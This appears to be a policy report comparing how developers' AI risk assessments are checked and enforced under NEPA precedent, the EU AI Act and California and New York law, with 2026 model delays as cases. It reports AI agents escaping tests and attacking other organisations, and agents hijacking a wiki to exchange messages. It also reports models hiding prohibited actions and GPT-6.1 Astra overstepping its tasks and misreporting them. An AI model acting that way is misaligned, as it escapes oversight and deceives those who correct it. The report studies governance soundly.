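The agency that writes an impact statement, or adopts a sponsor's draft, is the first to judge it. That agency is rarely neutral. For example, a highway agency that has spent years planning a bypass usually wants to build it. Other people can therefore object before the agency decides. The agency must publish the comments of the federal agencies it consults alongside its statement, so readers can see if the Army Corps of Engineers doubts that the wetland will recover.

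NEPA gives nobody a right to sue, so opponents of a project rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a court set aside a federal decision that is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court struck down rules that let nuclear licensing boards ignore environmental questions nobody had raised. After that decision, agencies knew that courts would enforce NEPA's procedure.

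Judges check whether the agency took a "hard look" at the effects, but the agency decides whether the project is wise. Suppose residents object that the noise forecast for the bypass uses old traffic figures. The judge will check whether the agency considered the objection and answered it reasonably, but will not prepare a new forecast. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on its own qualified experts even if the judge finds the other side more persuasive. *Seven County* strengthened this deference, and the Act of December 2026 added limits on lawsuits.

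An agency that ignored the residents' objection could still lose, and would probably have to redo that part of the study. That risk gives agencies a reason to answer every serious comment and to write very long documents.

The Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies, so US courts do not review a company's risk assessment in this way.

### What the AI Office can demand

In the EU, a developer decides whether its model's risk is acceptable before releasing it. The AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report, but the developer does not need its approval for either. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had formal powers to check the developer's judgement, and the AI Office carries out much of this work.

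The first is a power to request information. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask for the documents a developer has written under the Act and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The company from the hospital example might have to hand over the records of all 100 simulated attacks, even though its Model Report had to include only ten, chosen at random.

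If this information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can run its own evaluation of the model after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to use independent experts and to demand access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, extends this access to the model's weights and the computers that host it. Access can include everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity if this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

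When the Commission appoints an expert, it considers any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with a developer during at least the previous twelve months. The developer may object to the choice. Under the Code of Practice, by contrast, the developer chooses the outside evaluators who test its model before release.

The European Commission's third power, under *Article 93*, is to request measures. It can require safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A separate clause covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. That clause does not mention Article 55, which requires companies to assess risks, so the Commission may not be able simply to order a company to redo a poor risk assessment.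 It would have to ask for more information, evaluate the model and require safeguards, or fine the company.

A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding before it closes the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise remedies to end a case without a finding that they broke the law.

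Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million. According to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web, refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. If fined, it can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

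Outsiders who think an assessment is poor have fewer options than opponents of a bypass. A company that builds products on the model can complain, and the Commission must hear its views before closing proceedings that its complaint started. A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a risk or ask the Commission to request information. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and most work in academia, according to the European Commission. The Act gives patients of the region's hospitals no right to comment on the Model Report or to challenge it in court.

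### How the Commission has used its powers

For the first year, the AI Office relied on informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission still calls these its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The dialogues depend on cooperation, which can be slow. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026.

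The Commission sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies in August. A Commission spokesman described them as mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the Commission had asked the largest developers how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release. With these questions, the Commission was checking whether companies were following the required steps, not asking them to defend particular judgements about risk.

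In a more specific case, OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the Commission about their agents' attacks on other organisations before the attacks became public in July, according to a Reuters report on Euronext. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and models that are becoming harder to monitor.

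On 6 November the Commission sent both companies the further questions about their incidents and their changes to risk assessment. Virkkunen explained why to four journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

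The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. So far the Commission has not fined either company.

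Officials have also begun to comment on the quality of companies' submissions. OpenAI filed an incident report about a disused German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, warned that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned measures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He would not say when OpenAI filed its report. The incident happened in the spring, and Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

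It is unclear how far the Commission can judge what happens during testing. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests from which the agents escaped. But a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it requires developers to assess risks from developing a model. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a company's planning for its most dangerous tests could fall outside the AI Office's authority, at least until the model is on the market.

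The AI Office also has few people for this work. Earlier in 2026, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Christoph calls the office "significantly underresourced" and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' accounts. Until those are ready, it will probably depend heavily on outside experts and the companies' documents.

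### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a developer for a penalty, which may be up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur one by failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or by making a false statement. The Act does not let the attorney general test a model or replace a company's threshold with a stricter one.

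A dispute about the duty to follow a framework arose about a month after the Act took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required special safeguards at that level in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards and so breaking the framework, and therefore the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

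OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined strong hacking skills with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. It had found no long-range autonomy in its tests, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and was relying on substitutes.

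Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

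The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official action on the complaint seems to have become public since. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but over the attack on Hugging Face and under general law. A coalition of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, has also demanded answers from OpenAI about that attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

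If the complaint reached a court, the judge would have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote and decide whether the model met a condition that OpenAI measured. If the judge agreed with OpenAI's reading, SB 53 would give the judge no reason to ask whether a model with such hacking skills needed the safeguards anyway. OpenAI could prevent a similar complaint by rewriting the sentence and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

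### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor who checks compliance looks for departures from the company's framework. Judging whether the framework itself is adequate requires an outside standard, such as a rule on how much risk is acceptable or expert knowledge of how attacks happen.

Companies that set different safety margins can reach opposite verdicts on equally dangerous models. The hospital company set a margin of ten points, so its tier 2 began at 40 percent, and a model that scored 44 percent needed a filter. Suppose a rival with an equally dangerous model sets a margin of five points. Its tier 2 begins at 45 percent, so it can release the model without a filter. An Illinois auditor could pass both companies, because both followed their own written rules.

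The result could also depend on chance. The company attacked only 50 networks, so a second round could easily produce a score anywhere from 37 to 51 percent. Someone judging adequacy would ask why the company attacked so few networks, but an auditor checking compliance would only confirm that it ran the test and recorded the score correctly.

The table shows who can raise such questions about the hospital company, assuming that each law applied to it.

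| Question | EU AI Office | California attorney general | New York's office and research centre | Illinois auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the tests and install the safeguards it promised? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do the simulated networks resemble real hospitals? | Yes | Only if the company made a misleading claim about them | Can study this, but with unclear legal effect | Not required |
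| Is the limit for tier 2 low enough? | Yes | No | Can study this, but with unclear legal effect | Not required |

Among the states, New York may come closest to having an outside body judge whether an assessment is adequate. Its new Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and review companies' frameworks with the state's DIGIT office, according to The Paypers. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. The RAISE Act requires developers to describe ten subjects in detail but does not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer could probably comply with a dangerously high threshold if it described the threshold clearly. The centre could still criticise the threshold publicly, which might embarrass the company into lowering it.

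New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Most of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which even the higher penalty is small. The state can also act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson would not explain how.

### California's rules for auditors

SB 53 does not require audits, but California has since regulated AI auditors through SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. A legal summary on Mondaq calls them the country's first state framework for AI auditors.

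From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The term again concerns compliance, as it covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to follow state law.

Registered auditors must follow rules on independence:

- they may not take an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity;
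- they may not evaluate their own earlier work;
- they may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the same company in the previous twelve months.

The auditor's report must state the results, the limits of the audit, the measures taken to correct problems, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. An accounting firm in good standing with the state's Board of Accountancy automatically meets some of the requirements.

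SB 813 creates a second, voluntary status, the Independent Verification Organization. To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and can identify suitable metrics and methods. These organisations could therefore be better able to judge whether a company's tests are any good. They must also report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any funding that could affect their independence.

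Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor, but SB 813 offers an incentive. If somebody sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq notes that the meaning of this phrase is unclear, although a court might count the audit in the company's favour. If courts give audits much weight, the incentive could backfire, because a company would gain most from a respectable auditor that asked few difficult questions.

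On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to bring forward the start of both schemes to 2027. He also asked experts to consider stronger measures, including compulsory verification.

### Developer judgement against outside judgement

Developers have good reasons to want to judge their own assessments. They know how they trained the model, they have the engineers and computers to test it, and they can repeat a test the same afternoon if something looks wrong. A state official reading a two-page summary has none of these advantages. Outside judgement can also take so long that the developer replaces the model before the regulator reaches a conclusion. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, the Commission received the replies to its questions in late November, and formal proceedings might not begin until January.

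Approval by a public authority could also weaken a company's sense of responsibility. If the AI Office had approved the hospital company's filter and criminals got around it, the company could blame the office, which it can't do under the present rules.

The argument from expertise is weaker than it looks, however. Virkkunen's remark that companies do not always know what their agents are doing suggests that even the people who build a model can miss serious problems. Even a developer that understands its model perfectly can have a conflict of interest, because a release earns money and each extra month of testing delays that income. The hospital company could give respectable reasons for a margin of ten points or of five, but only the smaller one lets it release the model without a filter. Across dozens of such choices, even an honest company that wants to release will tend to prefer the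 convenient answer. SaferAI's finding that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk suggests that outsiders would struggle to notice this bias.

Outside judges can also have conflicts of interest. The developer pays the Illinois auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The Commission faces pressure from Washington. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. A government might therefore go easy on a weak assessment, or judge a good one harshly, for reasons that have little to do with the model.

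Experience under NEPA suggests that the conflict of interest is easier to manage if the writer has to answer critics. A highway agency writes the study of its own road, and a sponsor may draft it, but both know that an opponent can challenge the reasoning in court. The judge can review that reasoning without being a better engineer than the agency. A reviewer with similar powers could ask the hospital company's rival why it chose a five-point margin when its test could be off by seven, and reject an answer that did not address the problem. The AI Office could already ask that question through a request for information, but the state laws give nobody a clear right to insist on a good answer.

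## Whether an assessment can stop or change a release

NEPA lets an agency go ahead with a project even when an adequate assessment predicts serious harm, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a dispute over a ski resort. Some of the AI duties are stronger on paper because they make release depend on the result of the assessment. But the developer judges that result, and outsiders normally receive the documents only on the day of release. Developers delayed or restricted several powerful models in 2026, though they rarely gave a legal duty as the reason.

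### The ski resort and the mule deer

In the early 1980s a company needed a Forest Service permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, in a national forest in Washington State. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the state's game department warned that the valley could lose more than half of its 30,000 mule deer, and that the resulting drop in hunting would cost businesses over $3 million a year. The Forest Service expected the herd to shrink by about 15 percent and included the state's opposing view in its impact statement. In 1984 it approved a resort with 16 lifts for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest version it had studied.

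Four organisations sued. A federal appeals court held that the Forest Service had to develop measures to protect the deer before granting the permit, and to analyse the worst case if it could not get adequate data. The Supreme Court rejected both requirements, as HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of the state's history, recounts. Under NEPA an agency must discuss ways to reduce the harm in reasonable detail but does not have to adopt any of them. The Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected to lose every deer.

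The Court still thought the procedure mattered. An agency that must study the effects learns about them before committing its resources, and the public gets something concrete to criticise. A published study also warns other authorities. Most of the harm to the deer would have come from houses and shops outside the forest, which the county could limit through zoning if it knew in time. Similarly, a hospital could use an early report on a model's hacking ability to update its software before the model went on sale.

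Other laws can prohibit a project because of the facts in a NEPA study. The Court cited the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to approve actions likely to jeopardise a threatened species, and a transport law that allows a highway through a public park only if there is no prudent and feasible alternative. If the bypass crossed a park, the transport law might stop it, though the impact statement would not. No other state or federal law supplements the state AI laws by forbidding the release of a model because its risk assessment found too much risk.

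### How strongly each duty binds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* imposes the strongest condition. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, both individually and together. Several risks that are acceptable on their own could therefore still be unacceptable in combination. The signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. If the hospital company expected next month's update to push its model into tier 2, it would have to start preparing its filter before the update.

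The Code also goes further than *Robertson* on safeguards. The Forest Service could rely on measures that others might adopt later, whereas a signatory with an unacceptable risk must install its safeguards and then assess the risk again. But the signatory writes and applies the acceptance criteria itself. It can also revise them if it records the reasons in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new framework within five business days of approving it.

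Measure 4.2 is part of a voluntary code. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not expressly forbid releasing a model whose risks remain unacceptable. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that no such ban applies to it. If a signatory broke its promise, the Commission would have to show that this also breached the Act. The Commission probably could do so if the company had released a model after assessing its risks as unacceptable.

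SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework (text reproduced by Counsel Stack), so an assessment can stop a release if the framework provides for this.

Suppose the hospital company's framework promises not to release any model in tier 2 without a filter, and the filter is not ready for the planned release on 1 March 2027. The company could wait, or release the model anyway and risk a penalty of up to $1 million. It could also rewrite the promise on 28 February, release the model the next day, and publish the new framework with a justification by 30 March. The Act does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime. The attorney general could argue that the public is entitled to rely on the published version until the company publishes a new one. The company could answer that the Act gives it 30 days to publish a change but does not delay when the change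 takes effect.

The justification still has some value. The company would have to explain publicly why it moved a limit just before a model exceeded it, and the ban on misleading statements would apply to that explanation. Critics could compare the dates. A company that cares about its reputation might prefer to wait for the filter.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, while trusting companies to design their own risk practices. On that view, lawmakers deliberately gave the Act limited power to stop or change releases because they wanted to learn more before setting their own limits.

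The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but the report alone commits it to almost nothing, even if the findings are alarming. The hospital company could truthfully report that its model reached tier 2 and release it the same day, unless its framework ruled that out.

| Duty | Effect of an alarming result | How the developer can loosen the rule |
|---|---|---|
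| EU Code, Measure 4.2 | No release, further development or use until the risk is acceptable | Revise its criteria, with reasons for the AI Office |
| State frameworks | Whatever the framework promises | Revise the framework, with a public justification within 30 days |
| State transparency reports | None | Nothing to loosen |
| NEPA, for a federal agency | None, but the agency must finish the study before it acts | Choose the harmful project and explain why |

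NEPA's main obstacle is the time the study takes, which an agency cannot avoid. But an AI developer can test and document a model within its normal schedule, so the AI duties delay a release only if the results are bad and the company has promised to respond to them.

### What can still change on release day

California and New York accept a transparency report published "before, or concurrently with" the release. In the EU, Measure 7.7 requires a company to send the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any developments that matter beyond that model. The test results, sample records and outside evaluators' reports can come later.

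For a first model with systemic risk, released on Monday 1 March 2027, the dates would be:

- **15 February:** the last day for the company to approve its framework, which the AI Office receives within five business days;
- **before 1 March:** the company completes its full risk assessment;
- **1 March:** the company releases the model and publishes its transparency report, and the AI Office receives the Model Report or the interim version;
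- **22 March:** the last day for the full Model Report, if the company has delayed it.

The assessment therefore comes before the release, but the report can come at the same time or later. The test results can change the decision until the company makes it, but only its own staff, the outside evaluators and anyone it chooses to consult can object then. By 1 March the company has announced the model and promised it to customers, so an official who reads the report that afternoon can at best influence what happens afterwards.

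How much that matters depends on how the company distributes the model. Suppose the AI Office reads the full report on 22 March and notices that testers stopped attacking each simulated hospital after an hour, although real criminals would continue for days. If customers use the model on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its filter or withdraw the model the same day. If the company has released the weights, people will have been downloading them for three weeks, and it cannot recall those copies.

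It is easier to withdraw a hosted model than to remove a highway. On 12 June 2026, for instance, Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 p.m. and disabled two models for all its customers that day. A late report can therefore still protect people if someone reads it quickly and has grounds to act. But attackers might have used the model in the meantime, and the report would not help with flaws they had already found.

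Developers have some reason to wait until the day of release to publish. The last tests often finish shortly before it, and a detailed description of a dangerous ability could help attackers or rivals while the safeguards are still incomplete. But developers can publish some information earlier. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which it was still developing. The public therefore had nearly four weeks' warning before the model's release on 3 September, though the detailed evidence came only with the system card at launch.

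### Harm before any release

A report due at release comes too late if a model causes harm during internal use. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so no transparency report or Model Report on it was due yet.

Measure 4.2 also applies during development, because a signatory may continue developing or using a model only if the risk is acceptable. However, the Code requires the full assessment only before the model goes on the market. Before then, the company runs lighter tests at points it chooses and extends them if the results suggest it should. Its decision to run agents in a test environment may therefore rest on much less evidence than its decision to sell the model.

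Under the state laws, a large developer's framework must cover how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. Anthropic reports a review of this kind in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Early signs of the model's abilities worried the company enough to arrange, for the first time, a 24-hour internal review before widespread internal use, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

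The review missed mistakes in Anthropic's evaluation process, which the company discovered later. These mistakes could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's written reasoning too much. Anthropic also recorded rare cases in which its models took clearly prohibited actions, and a few in which they seemed to hide what they had done. Twenty-four hours is a short time to find such problems, and some might appear only in ordinary use. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer pause of 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for internal research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

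OpenAI now treats internal development as a danger in itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company wrote that the attack and its early findings about Astra had made stronger safeguards more urgent at every stage of training. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it distinguished between criminals misusing a model and a model taking harmful actions on its own, and noted that the second can happen during development as well as after release. After the attack, it had paused some training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and expand its monitoring. Some larger training runs waited longer, and the company restarted the main one on 28 August. It did not have to report any of these steps to a regulator beforehand.

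### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Even a report that binds nobody might influence a company that knows others will read it. In *Robertson*, the U.S. Supreme Court called NEPA's procedures "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", but it based this on reasoning about incentives, not on a count of projects that agencies had changed. Such a count would be hard to interpret. NEPA applied to every federal agency from 1970, so there are no similar agencies without the duty to compare them with. If an agency drops its worst idea before the first draft, there may also be no record of the change.

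The US Toxics Release Inventory is a better test of disclosure alone. A 1986 law requires many factories to report each year how much of certain chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. The reporting requirement does not limit releases. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half over roughly the first decade.

Several economists have asked how much of this decline the publicity caused. James Hamilton found that on the day in 1989 when the first figures came out, the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value, compared with what their shares would normally have been worth. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. This suggests that pressure from investors had some effect, although companies that attract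 bad publicity may also face more attention from regulators and neighbours.

The reported decline also overstates the real one. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount, so a chemical can disappear from the figures when the factory's use falls just below that amount. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that such thresholds might explain as much as 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

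The inventory is encouraging for AI laws in one respect, because it shows that companies can respond to a duty that only requires them to publish. But it measures every factory's releases in pounds of each chemical, so an investor can rank factories quickly. Frontier developers set their own thresholds, so a reader cannot easily tell whether one company's tier 2 is more dangerous than another's. A developer could also respond like the factories below the reporting limit, for example by calling an update too small to be a "substantial" modification.

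Shareholder influence is also uneven. Google and Meta have long been listed, while Anthropic went public only on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News. Investors might punish a company for admitting to a dangerous model, as they punished polluters, or reward it for having the most capable one. A powerful hacking model is partly a product and partly a hazard, whereas a factory's emissions don't attract investors.

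### The delays and restrictions of 2026

The table lists the main cases in which developers of powerful models restricted, withdrew or postponed them in 2026, with the reasons they gave.

| Case | What happened | Stated reason | Legal duty named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Access for selected partners only | Hacking ability | None |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Anthropic disabled both for all customers | Government directive | Export controls |
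| GPT-5.6, June | Limited preview for trusted partners | Government request | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September | Delays, then release with limits on hacking functions | Critical level in OpenAI's own framework | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI shelved the October release | Failure to meet its own safety bar | None |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Early training postponed by at least six weeks | Higher safety standard | None |

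Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software and restricted it to cybersecurity work. The company explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, and that attackers would benefit if everyone had access.

A footnote in the system card states that Anthropic's decision to withhold the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The assessment under that policy had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, so a duty to follow the policy would not have kept the model from the public. Anthropic withheld it because of test results that its formal thresholds did not capture. This is a reason to test models widely and not to rely on a framework to decide what happens afterwards.

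Anthropic said it published the card despite the limited access because it considered documenting the model important, but SB 53 may have required the document anyway. The law treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it for purposes other than mainly evaluating it. If the model's training exceeded 10^26 operations, the law would have required a transparency report once the partners had access.

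**Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.** In June the federal government intervened twice without using any of the laws on assessments. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order barred access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and that to comply, it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, though Anthropic believed it involved a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The government later relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

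The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 before it launched. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited a source who attributed the request to the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, and described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. OpenAI gave the request as its reason for the limited preview. The company's own framework did not require a limited preview, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, had not reached the critical level in its tests. The model found the beginnings of attacks on two web browsers but did not produce a working attack, Fortune (2026) reported.

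GPT-6 Astra is the case in which a framework came closest to working as intended. OpenAI's evaluations showed that the model could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on well-protected systems. The company concluded that Astra had reached the critical level in its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of development and release, and at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that extra safety checks can pause or stop legitimate work, so customers bore some of the burden.

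OpenAI published some of the evidence before the launch. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated version of the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The framework changed the conditions of the release and delayed it by some weeks, but did not prevent it. The 8.5 percent of requests that Astra failed to refuse might be harmless if other filters caught them, and OpenAI alone decided that they would be.

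SB 53 may have given OpenAI another reason to follow its Preparedness Framework. If that is the document the Act makes binding, as the Midas Project assumed in its earlier complaint, OpenAI could not lawfully have released Astra without the promised safeguards unless it had first changed the framework. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the Act, but a company would have little reason to do so in an announcement about safety. OpenAI might still have acted the same way without the Act, because it had followed a framework of this kind before any state law applied and the attack in July gave it strong reasons to be careful.

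**GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI delayed this model's release after tests found that it sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks and did not always report its actions accurately, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet the president and a week after it had paused training of its most advanced models.

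This is the clearest case of test results stopping a planned release. The state laws probably did not require OpenAI to stop, because overstepping instructions does not by itself make a model a catastrophic risk as those laws define it. Under the Code, such behaviour could count towards the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI has signed the Code, so Measure 4.2 would have forbidden the release if the company had judged that risk unacceptable. OpenAI did not explain its decision in those terms.

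A decision not to release also leaves outsiders with less information. The transparency report is due only when a company deploys a model, so OpenAI does not have to publish the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Under NEPA, an agency that completed an impact statement and then chose not to build the bypass would have published its reasons along with the study. A public account of the failure would help other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models.

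On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He wrote that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training and that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The delay could be longer if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

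Anthropic made this decision before there was a model to test, when it could still change its training plans. None of the laws requires a decision this early, and Anthropic could reverse it without breaking any of them. It has an incentive to do so, because Amodei called the company's delays costly and leading American developers are often only a few months apart. In the same essay, he asked for a law that would let regulators block the release or internal use of a model if they found the risk unacceptable.

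These cases don't show how often assessments change releases, because the public mostly hears about the delays that companies choose to announce. A company that receives a worrying result and releases its model on schedule has no reason to say so publicly. Announcing a delay also gives developers a reputation for caution, especially in a year when their agents had broken into other organisations. Still, the companies made real sacrifices, and for Mythos Preview and both versions of Astra they described the specific test results that led them to do so. The testing seems to have influenced the decisions, but it is much less certain that the legal duty to report the tests did.

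## What governments and legislatures learn from the reports

A report that reaches officials on release day comes too late to change that release, but it can still inform the next law. The OTA informed Congress by gathering the evidence on a whole technology and setting out legislators' options. The AI laws instead make each developer report on its own models, so a legislature will see the whole industry only if some office reads all the filings together and passes on what they have in common. California, New York and the EU have offices that could do this, but their laws require them to pass on very little.

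### What reaches California's legislature

California collects three kinds of confidential information, all exempt from the state's public records law. Developers send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can also report incidents there. The attorney general receives warnings from developers' employees. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill originally required risk assessments of internally used models to be made public, but amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries.

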